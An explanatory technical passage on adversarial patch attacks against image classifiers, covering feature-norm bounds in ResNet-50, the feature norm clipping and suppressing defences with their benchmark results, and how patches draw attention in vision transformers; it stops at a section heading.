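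For the 7 by 7 map, a patch that changed a single position would need a ratio above 49/1.414, or about 35. A change spread evenly over the whole map would need only 0.7. With the measured radius of 71 pixels, Yu and colleagues get a bound of 2.2, equivalent to spreading the change over about 16 positions.

The figure of 16 is plausible. If 71 pixels is the standard deviation of the Gaussian, and the width of the patch is ignored, a change centred on the middle of the map adds up to about 24 times its peak value. A change centred on a corner position adds up to about 11 times its peak value, because much of the Gaussian falls outside the picture. Sixteen lies between the two, as expected for patches placed at random.

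The patch affects a third of the map, and the largest change need only be a little over twice the average clean norm. The bound therefore does not require one enormous vector to outweigh the other 48. $R$ measures the change in a vector, not its final length. If the clean vector at that position has average length, a change of 2.2 times the average can leave the patched vector anywhere between 1.2 and 3.2 times the average, depending on the direction of the change. Measurements are needed to show that patched vectors are very long.

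### What the measurements show

Yu and colleagues pasted a universal patch, made with Karmon and colleagues' method and covering 5% of the picture, at random places in ImageNet photographs. The length of the longest feature vector in ResNet-50's last feature map clearly separated patched pictures from clean ones. $R$ exceeded 2.2 in 99.2% of the pictures. The other 0.8% do not necessarily contradict the derivation, which applies only where the target class outscores the original class.

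The 99.2% figure comes from a one-sided test, which any bound below 2.2 would also have passed. A stricter test would vary the patch size or the network's effective receptive field and check whether the ratio changes as the formula predicts.

Yu and colleagues also measured the ratio at the end of each of ResNet-50's four stages of layers. They used the average change at the centre of the patch instead of a single maximum, which means little in early feature maps because those maps are uneven.

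| Feature map | Grid | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| End of first stage | 56 by 56 | 1.05 |
| End of second stage | 28 by 28 | 1.80 |
| End of third stage | 14 by 14 | 2.98 |
| End of fourth stage (last map) | 7 by 7 | 3.39 |

The ratio of 1.05 at the end of the first stage is unremarkable. Replacing one feature vector with another of the same length, at right angles to it, gives a ratio of 1.41, so pasting in a piece of an ordinary photograph might well produce as large a ratio. A ratio of 3.39 cannot arise that way, because if the clean vector had average length, the patched vector must be at least 2.4 times as long.

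Yu and colleagues offer a reason why long vectors should appear in feature maps before the last one. They work backwards through a convolution, from its output to the input that must have produced it. For a filter with the weights 1 and 0.5, a single spike in the output requires an input of 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 and so on, which fades quickly. Long vectors around the patch in a layer's output therefore suggest long vectors around the patch in its input.

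This part of the argument is weaker than the rest, and the measured ratios are better evidence. It covers only one channel in one dimension, leaves out ReLU, and fails for some filters. For example, with three equal weights, the required input repeats 1, −1, 0 without fading. Yu and colleagues conclude only that the earlier map "may also have" long vectors there.

Other researchers found the same concentration by different methods. *LanCe* (2019) reports, for one example, an average activation of about 110 for image patterns from a patch, against 3.5 for patterns with ordinary content. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) maps the squared feature norm (the sum of squared channel values) in a face recognition network, and nearly all of it lies on the patch. Squaring exaggerates the contrast, though, since a vector three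 times as long as its neighbours appears nine times as strong.

Xiang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with image-specific patches covering 3% of the picture. They tried five random locations in each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs and kept the most successful attack, and the network misclassified 99.9% of the photographs. The patches produced extremely large logits for the wrong class at some positions. They also raised the share of positions that favoured a wrong class from 59.9% to 84.4%, an increase of 24.5 points, or 12 of the 49 positions. That is close to the 16 implied by the bound of 2.2, although the two figures measure different things and come from different kinds of patch. Xiang and colleagues therefore attribute the attack's success to the network's large receptive fields and plain averaging.

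None of this shows that a patch needs large activations, which it might produce only because nothing in its training discourages them. Han, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *ScaleCert* by adding a penalty on first-layer activation to the attacker's objective. Raising the penalty's weight from 0 to 0.01 cut the attack's success rate to 7.9%. This is the most direct evidence that patches depend on strong activations, but it covers only the first layer, and a better optimisation method might find a patch that fools the model while keeping those activations low.

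Han and colleagues also found the patch easy to see in the first layer, where the 200 strongest positions formed a single cluster in about 75% of patched pictures but more than three clusters in more than 75% of clean ones. This is compatible with Yu and colleagues' modest ratio of 1.05 at the end of the first stage, because a patch can contain most of the strongest responses even if the average change across it is ordinary.

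### An estimate, not a theorem

A true lower bound requires every simplification to make the attacker's task look easier than it is. Setting the bracket to $\sqrt{2}$ does this, because no patch can exceed this value when the two weight vectors are at right angles. Setting the clean cosine to 1 makes the task look harder, because it overstates the clean picture's evidence for its class and so raises the bound.

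The clean cosine is certainly below 1. In Xiang and colleagues' pictures, 59.9% of positions favoured a wrong class before any attack. Karjauv found that ResNet-50 favoured the right class in only 33.7% of the positions that overlap the object. ResNet-50 applies ReLU before pooling, so its feature vectors have no negative entries, while class weights have both signs. In *Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes*, Méndez, Confalonieri and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) trained a small network to tell class weights from image features with 99.75% accuracy, though they used newer models than ResNet-50.

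If the clean cosine were 0.5 and the attack reached its ideal $\sqrt{2}$, the bound would fall from 2.2 to 1.1. If the cosine were still 0.5 but the attack reached only half of $\sqrt{2}$, the bound would return to 2.2. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that neither limit is generally reached and rely on the two errors roughly cancelling. The measurements are consistent with this, but the derivation does not guarantee it.

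The assumption about right angles has better support. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that if training continues after a network has stopped making mistakes on its training pictures, the cosine between any two class weight vectors approaches $-1/(C-1)$, where $C$ is the number of classes. For 1,000 classes this is about −0.001, almost a right angle. But they trained their ImageNet networks for 300 epochs without altering the pictures, and an ordinary pretrained ResNet-50 may never reach this state, in which case similar classes could keep similar weights. Redoing the derivation for two classes whose weights have a cosine of 0.5, and including the clean evidence for the target, lowers the bound to about 1.6.

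Weight lengths probably matter little in practice. Papyan and colleagues found that they become more equal as training goes on. When Méndez and colleagues discarded both the lengths and the constants $b_y$ from the convolutional network ConvNeXt, its accuracy fell only from 83.29% to 82.67%. Yu and colleagues instead justify their assumption about the lengths by noting that the target can be chosen freely. This is a poor reason, because an attacker could then choose a class with long weights, which needs a smaller change.

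### Patches and networks that fit the argument less well

A larger patch changes more positions directly, so it can succeed with shorter vectors. The toaster patch disguised as a peace sign needed about 35% of the picture, which is the area of 17 positions before any spreading. Perhaps it needed this much area because the disguise kept it from producing very long vectors, but nobody seems to have measured this.

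Shape has a similar effect. A patch that covers 5% of the picture and is four times as wide as it is high spans almost 45% of the picture's width, so its influence hardly declines in that direction. Yu and colleagues' clipping layer, which shortens long feature vectors, was 2.9 percentage points less effective against such a patch than against a square one.

The derivation ignores the clean picture's evidence for the target class, which is not valid for image-specific patches because the attacker can choose a class to which the network already gives a fairly high logit, such as a similar breed of dog. If that logit starts at 80% of the original class's, the patch has to supply only the remaining 20%, and the bound falls from 2.2 to about 0.4. Untargeted attacks have the same advantage because they can use any close runner-up. Large local logits still appeared in Xiang and colleagues' untargeted,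 image-specific attacks, so long vectors may be common even where the derivation does not require them.

Average pooling gives every position the same weight, but a patch's location still matters. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) describes a test of ten ready-made patches, in three sizes, at every second pixel position on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Some locations were consistently more vulnerable than others. The estimate accounts for the fact that a patch near a corner influences fewer positions and so needs a larger peak, but it leaves out other effects of location, such as whether the patch covers the object.

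Some networks do not use average pooling. VGG16, which classified the banana as a toaster, passes its last feature map to a layer with separate weights for every position. According to *Filtered-ViT* (2025), the original patch tests also included VGG19, which has the same design. In these networks, a patch's share of the result depends on the trained weights for its position, not on a fixed factor of 1/49. Universal patches still fool them, so average pooling cannot be the whole reason that such patches exist. The derivation explains what a patch must do to change the answer of a network that averages.

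The derivation also does not apply to a network that averages at the end but spreads information widely before that. *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (2024) compares models that assign a class to every pixel and finds that those with wider effective receptive fields are more vulnerable to patches. It attributes this mainly to attention.

Attention can carry evidence far across a picture. Karjauv found that Swin, a transformer that also averages its final vectors, predicted the object's class somewhere in the background in 89.2% of pictures. When Karjauv covered the object, the figure fell to 35.8%, so most of that evidence had come from the object itself. For ResNet-50, the figures were 34.5% with the object visible and 28.7% with it covered. In a network like Swin, a patch can have effects far from where it sits, and the Gaussian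 fall-off behind the bound of 2.2 no longer holds.

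## Clipping and suppressing feature norms

If a patch works by producing a few very long feature vectors, shortening them should remove most of its effect. Yu and colleagues built a defence on this idea, called feature norm clipping (FNC). It is a small layer inserted between the existing layers of a trained network. The layer processes clean and patched pictures in the same way, without detecting the patch.

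### The clipping rule

At each position $i$ of a feature map, FNC compares the length of the feature vector $f_i$ with a threshold and puts out a new vector $g_i$:

$$g_i=\frac{f_i}{\lVert f_i\rVert}\,\min\big(\lVert f_i\rVert,\ \alpha\bar f\,\big),\qquad \bar f=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lVert f_j\rVert$$

Here $\bar f$ is the average feature norm over the $n$ positions of the map, and $\alpha$ is a constant that the defender chooses. The fraction is a vector of length 1 that points the same way as $f_i$. FNC shortens any $f_i$ longer than $\alpha\bar f$ to that length, keeping its channel values in proportion, and leaves the others unchanged. For example, if the average is 2 and $\alpha=1.1$, the limit is 2.2, so the vector (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (1.32, 1.76).

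Because the threshold is a multiple of the average, the same $\alpha$ can serve every layer, even if typical norms differ a lot between layers. A fixed ceiling would need separate tuning for each layer. Xiang and colleagues considered a fixed ceiling for PatchGuard, a defence that clips and masks evidence in the last feature map. They capped each position's score for a class. A cap at the highest score found on clean pictures would cut off the extreme scores that patches produce without reducing clean accuracy, but lower caps did reduce it.

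FNC clips much harder than that. With $\alpha=1.0$ it shortens every vector that is longer than average, whether or not there is a patch. In the norm maps that Yu and colleagues show, the lengths even out on clean pictures as well as on patched ones. Clipping removes information held in the length of the longest vectors, so the method can only work if the network needs little of that information. ResNet-50 seems to need little of it, since its clean accuracy only falls from 76.1% to 73.3% with $\alpha=1.1$.

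### Why clipping once is not enough

ResNet-50's last feature map has 49 vectors. Suppose the four nearest the patch have norm 10 and the other 45 have norm 1. The norms add up to 85, and the four vectors account for 40 of that, or 47%. The average norm is 1.73, so with $\alpha=1.1$ the threshold is 1.91. FNC shortens the four vectors to 1.91 and leaves the other 45 unchanged. This reduces the four vectors' share of the total to about 15%. Their share would be 8% if all 49 vectors had the same norm, so clipping removes most of the patch's advantage.

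If the four vectors instead have norm 100, they raise the average to 9.08 and the threshold to 9.99. Clipping makes them ten times shorter, but they still hold about 47% of the total, the same share as in the first example before clipping. The patch's own vectors count towards the average, so making them longer also raises the limit on their length.

A second clipping uses a new average, computed from the shortened vectors. The table shows how the four vectors' share of the total norm falls when FNC is applied several times in a row.

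| Norm of the four vectors | Before clipping | After one clipping | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47% | 15% | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 90% | 47% | 15% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 89% | 45% | 14% |

This calculation includes only the vectors' lengths. In a real network, each block computes new vectors between one clipping and the next, so the patch's vectors can grow again, although they start from a shorter length.

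Suppose a patch lengthens $m$ of the $n$ vectors to the same large norm $L$. The average norm is then at least $mL/n$ and the threshold at least $\alpha mL/n$, so a single clipping shortens those vectors by a factor of at most $n/(\alpha m)$. For four vectors out of 49 and $\alpha=1.1$, this limit is 11. In ResNet-50's last feature map, the influence of a 5% patch is equivalent to an equal change at about 16 positions, and for 16 long vectors the limit is 2.8. The map at the end of the first stage has 3,136 positions, of which a 5% patch covers about 157, so the limit there is 18.

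Clipping can therefore do most in the early layers, where the patch's influence has not yet spread. But there is less to clip there, because the change the patch causes, relative to the average clean norm, is only about a third as large at the end of the first stage as in the last map. Neither end of the network is ideal for a single clipping layer, which is a good reason to use many. Yu and colleagues measured this relative change in a ResNet-50 with FNC at several depths and found it smaller than in the unprotected network, and the difference grew with depth.

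### Fitting the layers into a trained network

Modern convolutional networks are built as a series of similar modules, and Yu and colleagues apply feature norm clipping (FNC) to the feature map that each module outputs. In ResNet-50, FNC follows each of the 16 residual blocks. In Inception-V3, whose modules apply filters of several sizes side by side, it follows each inception module. In MobileNet-V2, a network designed for phones, it follows each inverted residual block.

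FNC has no trainable parameters, and the defender doesn't need any examples of patches. The weights of the network stay as they were. One thing does have to change, which is the stored statistics for batch normalisation. This is a step inside the modules that brings each channel to a standard range:

$$\hat z=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{v+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

Here $z$ is a channel value, $\mu$ and $v$ are the channel's mean and variance, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are trained constants, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. During use, the network applies the $\mu$ and $v$ recorded from the training pictures, which are no longer correct once features are clipped. If a channel had a standard deviation of 2 during training and FNC reduces it to 1, the network still divides by 2, and the next layers get values half as large as those they were trained on. Yu and colleagues therefore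 run the training pictures through the network with FNC in place and record new statistics, which they say takes only a little extra time.

The running cost is small too. In ResNet-50, FNC adds about 5.0% to the number of arithmetic operations.

The formula takes the average norm over a single picture, but a blogger's short PyTorch version, published with notes on the paper by Yu and colleagues, averages over the whole batch of pictures that the network processes together. This is an easy programming mistake to make, and it causes the threshold for one picture to depend on the others in the batch. If some of these are clean, a patch raises the threshold for its picture less than it would alone, so a test could make the defence look better than it is.

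### The effect on gradients

A white-box attacker improves a patch by following gradients, and FNC changes them at every vector it clips. If a small change makes such a vector longer, the output hardly changes, because FNC cuts it back to the threshold. If the change moves the vector sideways by a small amount, the vector turns, and the clipped vector turns with it. But the clipped vector is shorter, so its tip moves less. Yu and colleagues express both effects in one formula:

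$$\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial f_i}=\frac{\alpha\bar f}{\lVert f_i\rVert}\,(I-P_i)+\varepsilon_i,\qquad P_i=\frac{f_i f_i^{\top}}{\lVert f_i\rVert^2}$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and $P_i$ picks out the part of a change that lies along $f_i$. The factor $I-P_i$ therefore removes changes in length and keeps changes in direction. The fraction multiplying it is the clipped length divided by the original length. In the example with four vectors of norm 10, this is 1.91/10 = 0.19, so a change perpendicular to $f_i$ has about a fifth of its former effect. Vectors below the threshold keep their full gradient. Yu and colleagues show this reduced influence in maps of the effective receptive field for patched pictures, which are clearly darker at the patch when the network uses FNC.

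The last term, $\varepsilon_i$, is the influence of $f_i$ on the average norm. Yu and colleagues treat it as zero. This is reasonable for a single small change, because lengthening one vector by 1 raises the threshold by only $\alpha/n$, or 0.02. But this term is the only reason a single clipping failed in the example with norm 100. If all four vectors grow by 1, each clipped vector grows by 0.09, and if all four grow by 90, each clipped vector grows by 8. An attacker who can make vectors that long can exploit the term, but doing so is harder when FNC has already acted at every earlier block.

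Small gradients do not by themselves show that a model is robust, since they may only slow an attacker down. With FNC, the gradients at least shrink because the clipped vector changes less when the patch changes. But both attacks that Yu and colleagues used follow gradients, so the main experiments still depend on how well the attacker's optimisation worked with small gradients.

### Results against white-box patches

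Yu and colleagues compared FNC with three other defences on ImageNet. They made the patches with two methods, the original one from Brown and colleagues and *LaVAN*, and used "toaster" as the target class.

The other three defences work as follows:

- Digital watermarking, proposed by Hayes in 2018, computes a saliency map, which shows how strongly the classification reacts to each pixel. It then masks dense clusters of salient pixels before the network classifies the picture.
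- Local gradient smoothing also alters the picture beforehand, but it looks for large differences between neighbouring pixels. It damps regions where it finds them.
- PatchGuard searches the last feature map for a suspicious window and masks it. Here the window was four positions wide.

The attacks were white-box in each case. For FNC and PatchGuard, the attacker optimised the patch on the altered network. For local gradient smoothing, the attacker included the smoothing step when computing gradients. Digital watermarking has steps with no usable gradient, so the attacker applied them in the forward pass and ignored them in the backward pass.

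The table gives the percentage of pictures that each network classified correctly, first without a patch and then with each of the two patches.

| Network and patch | No defence | PatchGuard | Digital watermarking | Local gradient smoothing | FNC, $\alpha=1.0$ | FNC, $\alpha=1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no patch | 76.1 | 67.0 | 42.4 | 69.8 | 72.4 | 73.3 |
| ResNet-50, Brown and colleagues | 0.3 | 33.8 | 32.3 | 1.0 | 58.6 | 59.6 |
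| ResNet-50, *LaVAN* | 0.3 | 31.6 | 32.7 | 0.6 | 58.3 | 59.5 |
| Inception-V3, no patch | 77.9 | 74.8 | 35.6 | 75.0 | 71.6 | 74.3 |
| Inception-V3, Brown and colleagues | 0.4 | 28.8 | 32.4 | 1.2 | 58.7 | 59.6 |
| Inception-V3, *LaVAN* | 0.3 | 23.3 | 30.2 | 1.7 | 58.8 | 59.0 |
| MobileNet-V2, no patch | 71.6 | 63.0 | 38.0 | 65.3 | 64.1 | 65.5 |
| MobileNet-V2, Brown and colleagues | 4.7 | 29.7 | 23.4 | 10.5 | 51.9 | 49.5 |
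| MobileNet-V2, *LaVAN* | 4.8 | 27.4 | 23.1 | 11.5 | 52.0 | 48.9 |

FNC, a layer with nothing to train, raises ResNet-50's accuracy under attack from almost zero to nearly 60%. It beats the next best defence by at least 19 points on every network. On clean pictures, FNC usually reduces accuracy the least of the four defences, but on Inception-V3, PatchGuard and local gradient smoothing both reduce it slightly less.

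With $\alpha=1.1$, ResNet-50 still loses 13.7 points of accuracy to the first patch, so the fooling rate is at least 19%. Any opaque square of the same size would probably cause some of that loss, since it would hide part of the picture. A comparison with a plain grey square would show how much, but the results don't include one.

Digital watermarking keeps about as much of its clean accuracy under attack as FNC does. On ResNet-50, its robust accuracy against the *LaVAN* patch is 77% of its clean accuracy, compared with 81% for FNC with $\alpha=1.1$. It looks poor in the table because it classifies so few clean pictures correctly. On a clean picture, as *Local Gradients Smoothing* points out, the saliency map marks the object itself, and the defence then erases what the network needs most. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) makes the same criticism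 of saliency-based defences in general. The loss of clean accuracy varies widely between tests. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) cites a drop of 12% for VGG19, *Local Gradients Smoothing* reports 22.8%, and Yu and colleagues' figures for ResNet-50 imply 33.7 points.

Local gradient smoothing, by contrast, reduces accuracy on clean pictures relatively little but gives almost no protection once the attacker takes it into account. The method relies on pixel values changing abruptly inside a patch. Many patches have such changes, but as Yu and colleagues note, a patch can work without them, and attackers often penalise them anyway in patches meant for printing.

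The ranking of smoothing and digital watermarking depends on the attack. *Local Gradients Smoothing* found that smoothing had the highest accuracy on patched pictures, with watermarking second. In Yu and colleagues' white-box test, watermarking did far better than smoothing, but its accuracy of 32% may be an overestimate because the attacker had only approximate gradients for watermarking and exact ones for smoothing. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* reports that white-box attacks easily break both. It also cites the original result for watermarking, 63% accuracy against untargeted patches covering 2% of the picture, which was measured on only 400 pictures.

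The comparison is not quite fair to PatchGuard, which was designed for networks in which each feature vector depends on only a small part of the picture. In those networks, a patch can affect only a few positions. In ResNet-50, a patch can in principle affect all 49, so a window of four positions won't contain its influence. The test therefore shows that FNC is a better addition to an ordinary network, but it provides little evidence about how well PatchGuard works on the networks it was designed for.

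### Combining clipping with adversarial training

Yu and colleagues also compared FNC with Defense against Occlusion Attacks (DOA), which Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik proposed in 2020. DOA retrains the network using adversarial training, in which the defender attacks the network during training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. Making a full patch at every step would take far too long, so DOA uses a simulated attack that takes less computation.

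Even with this saving, Yu and colleagues thought DOA required too much computation for ImageNet. They instead used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, with a ResNet-110 network and "dog" as the target class.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Patch of Brown and colleagues | *LaVAN* patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 28.1% | 27.2% |
| Digital watermarking | 49.1% | 39.2% | 33.7% |
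| Local gradient smoothing | 91.7% | 33.7% | 35.0% |
| DOA | 93.4% | 46.9% | 44.8% |
| PatchGuard | 92.5% | 54.6% | 54.9% |
| FNC, $\alpha=1.2$ | 92.7% | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| FNC and DOA | 91.9% | 68.0% | 67.3% |

FNC's large lead over PatchGuard on ImageNet doesn't carry over here, where the two are within 0.2 points of each other in every column. Yu and colleagues attribute the ImageNet lead to FNC acting on many feature maps, while PatchGuard acts only on the last.

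Clipping beats DOA by about eight to ten points without retraining the network, and the two defences combine well. Against the patch of Brown and colleagues, DOA alone adds 18.8 points to the undefended network's robust accuracy and FNC alone adds 26.6. Together they add 39.9, not far below the sum of 45.4, and the results against the *LaVAN* patch are almost the same. The two defences seem to correct largely different failures, since the combination would otherwise do little better than FNC alone. This may be because clipping limits the length of the patch's vectors while training makes the network less easily misled by their direction, but nobody has tested this directly.

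The combination lowers clean accuracy by a modest 2.2 points, but it requires new training, so the defender loses the main convenience of FNC. The computation required has remained an obstacle for this type of defence. According to *PBCAT* (2025), only a few early papers had trained classifiers on adversarial patches, and extending their methods to object detectors would take a prohibitive amount of computation.

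### How sensitive the result is

Yu and colleagues ran all their further tests on ResNet-50 with ImageNet, using the *LaVAN* attack with a 5% patch. They compared the results with a reference robust accuracy of 58.3%, obtained with $\alpha=1.0$ and a square "toaster" patch.

Raising $\alpha$ or using fewer FNC layers improves clean accuracy because the network behaves more like the original, but robust accuracy drops if $\alpha$ is too large or there are too few layers. Yu and colleagues always kept the layer after the last residual block and spread the others evenly through the network. They recommend a fairly large number of layers and an $\alpha$ between 1.0 and 1.1.

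Within that range, there isn't always a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. On ResNet-50 and Inception-V3, $\alpha=1.1$ gave better results than 1.0 on clean pictures and against both patches, presumably because harder clipping also removes evidence for the real object. Only MobileNet-V2 shows the expected trade-off, where $\alpha=1.0$ lowers clean accuracy by 1.4 points and raises accuracy under attack by two to three points.

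The target class matters more than this. Robust accuracy was 55.7% against a "paper towel" patch, 57.5% for "black swan", 58.3% for "toaster" and 63.3% for "water jug". These four results span 7.6 points, so a one-point difference between two settings means little. An attacker who doesn't care which wrong answer the model gives could try many classes and keep the most effective patch, so the worst result across a thousand classes may well be lower than 55.7%.

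FNC relies on the patch's influence being concentrated, and a long, thin patch spreads it out. Robust accuracy barely changed, at 58.1%, when the patch was twice as wide as it was high, but fell to 55.4% when it was four times as wide. A wider patch increases the norm of more vectors in each row of the feature map, which raises the average norm and therefore the threshold. Larger patches should have the same effect. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that FNC no longer helped when they enlarged an adaptive patch against an object detector.

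Image-specific patches are a harder test for FNC. Yu and colleagues optimised each patch for one picture, but required it to work anywhere in that picture. Robust accuracy fell by 7.7 points, to 50.6%. One might expect a larger drop, because an image-specific patch can exploit the particular picture and doesn't need feature vectors as long as a universal patch does. Yu and colleagues say they don't know why FNC still works so well here. One possibility is that a patch which has to work in any position still needs strong features of its own. A patch optimised for a single fixed place might do more damage.

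Yu and colleagues also show a picture, labelled "chocolate sauce", that the network still misclassifies after FNC clips the feature vectors. They suspect that the sauce has too little texture to produce long feature vectors, so the patch's vectors outweigh them even after clipping.

The example with 49 vectors shows how this can happen. Suppose that 40 vectors belong to a background that supports no class and have norm 1, five belong to the sauce and have norm 0.5, and four belong to the patch. Even repeated clipping leaves the patch's vectors with norms of about 1.05, because the background keeps the average up. The patch's norms then add up to 4.2, against 2.5 for the sauce. If both sets of vectors point equally well towards their own class, the patch's class scores higher. FNC shortens long vectors but does not lengthen the short vectors of a weak object, and adjusting $\alpha$ within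 the useful range would not change that.

### From clipping to suppressing

Clipping gives every vector above the threshold the same length. With feature norm suppressing (FNS), the more a vector exceeds the threshold, the shorter it becomes. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe FNS in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Against Universal Patch Attacks Through Feature Norm Suppressing*, which first appeared online in 2023. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) summarises it as an extension of clipping that resets feature norms with non-increasing functions. Like FNC, FNS has no parameters to train and can go into a network at several depths.

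An invented function shows what this can achieve. It multiplies the threshold by the ratio of threshold to original length, so a vector at twice the threshold ends up at half of it. In the earlier example with four vectors of norm 100, clipping shortened them to the threshold of 9.99, which left them with 47% of the total norm. The invented function would shorten them to 1.0 and leave them with 8%, the same share as any other four vectors. If they had started with norm 10, they would end up at 0.36, well below the vectors around them. Over a wide range, extra length would therefore hurt a patch, whereas under clipping it is at worst useless.

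The drawback is that clean pictures have long vectors too, often on the object. A function that punishes length would weaken these as well.

The method's code, which jschenthu published as *FNS*, has three variants. FNS-C clips the feature norms. The program files for FNS-E and FNS-G have "exp" and "gaussian" in their names, so the new norm presumably falls off exponentially in FNS-E and along a bell-shaped curve in FNS-G. Each variant takes two settings, which the table gives in the order "clp", "dr". The first appears to be the threshold as a multiple of the average norm, since FNS-C uses the same values that FNC used for $\alpha$. The second seems to control how quickly the norm falls beyond the threshold.

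| Variant | CIFAR-10, 10% patch | ImageNet, 5% patch | VOC07, 8% patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FNS-C | 1.2 and 1.0 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 1.35 and 1.0 |
| FNS-E | 1.25 and 1.5 | 1.15 and 1.5 | 1.4 and 1.5 |
| FNS-G | 1.25 and 2.0 | 1.13 and 2.0 | 1.4 and 2.0 |

FNS-C and FNS-E use the same classification program and differ only in their settings, which suggests that clipping is the special case where the second setting is 1.0. For an undefended network, the program sets the threshold to 1,000 times the average, which effectively switches the layer off.

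The two smoother variants always have a slightly higher threshold than plain clipping. This fits the drawback just described, because if a vector loses more once it crosses the threshold, the defender has to keep more ordinary vectors below it.

The rest of the procedure resembles that of FNC. On ImageNet, jschenthu recomputes the batch-normalisation statistics separately for each variant, then optimises a patch against the network with FNS in place. The CIFAR-10 program can also combine any variant with DOA.

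### Suppression in object detectors

The third column of the table covers object detection on VOC07, a collection of photographs from 2007 in which people have marked the objects with boxes. The code pads the photographs to squares, resizes them to 416 pixels a side and runs a vanishing attack on them, with a patch allowed to cover 8% of the area.

The argument for clipping doesn't carry over directly to object detection, because a detector never averages the whole feature map into one answer. It computes scores for many candidate boxes at different positions. To hide an object some distance away, a patch has to change the feature vectors at the object's position. These need not become long, since low objectness could just as well come from vectors that are short or point in the wrong direction. Long vectors at the patch may still help the attacker, because each later convolution sums neighbouring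 vectors, and a very long one can outweigh those next to it.

The thresholds for VOC07 are higher than those for ImageNet, at 1.35 to 1.4 times the average norm instead of 1.1 to 1.15. Detectors may depend more than classifiers on differences in feature norm between objects and background. If so, a threshold close to the average would make real objects harder to detect. The jschenthu repository gives the settings for running the attack on a detector but no accuracy figures for the defence.

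Sun and colleagues independently compared FNC and FNS, but against targeted universal perturbations, mainly faint ones that cover the whole picture, rather than patches. The attack produced its target class 55.9% of the time with FNC and 62.3% with FNS, compared with 79.4% without a defence in their main experiment. Robust accuracy was about 15% with either method, barely above the 12.6% without one. FNC lowered clean accuracy by 7.3 points and FNS by only 1.3, as would be expected if FNS had been set to clip less of the ordinary signal.

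Sun and colleagues conclude that limiting feature norms does little against targeted universal perturbations. The theory predicts this for faint perturbations, because a change spread over the whole picture should not lengthen only a few vectors. If all the vectors lengthen together, their average norm rises too, so FNC clips none of them.

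## How a patch draws attention in a vision transformer

In ResNet-50, every position in the last feature map has a weight of 1/49 in the average, so a patch gains influence mainly by producing long feature vectors. A vision transformer instead computes each token's share of the attention from the image, so a patch can raise its own share.

### One token among 197

Suppose one token has the attention score $s$ and the other 196 all have a score of 0. The softmax then gives the first token the attention weight

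$$a=\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+196}$$

| Score $s$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.5% | 1.4% | 3.6% | 22% | 43% | 67% | 94% |

The weight rises slowly at first and then much faster. Going from 0 to 1 adds less than one percentage point, while going from 4 to 5 adds 21.

A key vector of typical length can produce a score of 8. Queries and keys in the Base model have 64 entries, so if the entries have variance 1, a typical vector has a length of about 8. When a query and a key of that length point the same way, their dot product is 64, and dividing by $\sqrt{64}$ gives a score of 8. A patch can thus dominate a query's attention by changing the direction of the patch's key, without increasing the key's length. One key can dominate the attention of many queries only if those queries point in similar directions.

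To change the classification, a patch has to draw attention in enough heads and layers, and the values it passes on have to push the output away from the correct class. Drawing attention in one head doesn't determine the classification, because the model adds that head's output to the existing token, which keeps earlier information.

### The same attack on matched models

Gu and colleagues measured fooling rates of 30.6% for ResNet-50 and 61.5% for DeiT-small against a patch the size of one tile. To make the models as comparable as they could, they trained both in the same way. The two also have similar numbers of parameters (25 and 22 million) and similar clean accuracy (78.8% and 79.9%). Matching is necessary because training details alone can change robustness a great deal. In one of their tests, a ResNet-18 with weight standardisation, which rescales the filters, had a fooling rate of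 51.3%. Adding group normalisation, which rescales groups of channels, raised it to 71.1% with almost no effect on clean accuracy.

The table gives fooling rates for adversarial tiles and for tiles with natural corruption, such as noise or blur, at the highest of five levels.

| Tiles changed, out of 196 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small |
|---|---|---|
| 1 adversarial | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 2 adversarial | 59.3% | 95.4% |
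| 4 adversarial | 87.2% | 100% |
| 32 corrupted | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| 96 corrupted | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| 196 corrupted | 49.8% | 38.9% |

The transformer, DeiT, is more vulnerable than ResNet to adversarial tiles but more robust to corrupted ones. Gu and colleagues explain both results by attention. In their attention maps, DeiT gives less weight to corrupted tiles that cover the object, whereas ResNet treats them like any others. An adversarial tile exploits DeiT's ability to shift its attention by drawing that attention to itself.

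They measured this by computing how sensitive the true class's score is to each pixel of a patched image. The patched tile, which covers 0.5% of the image, accounted for 2.0% of the total sensitivity in DeiT-small and 0.4% in ResNet-50. The most sensitive pixel lay inside the patch 8.3% of the time in DeiT-small and 0.17% of the time in ResNet-50. The patch therefore has more of the transformer's sensitivity than its area would predict, but most of the sensitivity lies elsewhere. Gu and colleagues' analysis assumes that the patch's attention weight is close to 1, which these measurements do not show.

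The patch's position matters much less in the transformer than in the convolutional network. ResNet-18's fooling rate ranged from 17% with the patch in some corners to 60% with it near the centre, while DeiT-tiny's mostly stayed between 50% and 70%. ResNet-18 was still easier to fool near the centre when the picture's main object was in a corner, so this weakness comes from the network's design, which lets pixels at the centre affect more feature vectors. In DeiT, attention connects all tiles from the first layer on, wherever they are.

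### Alignment with the tiles

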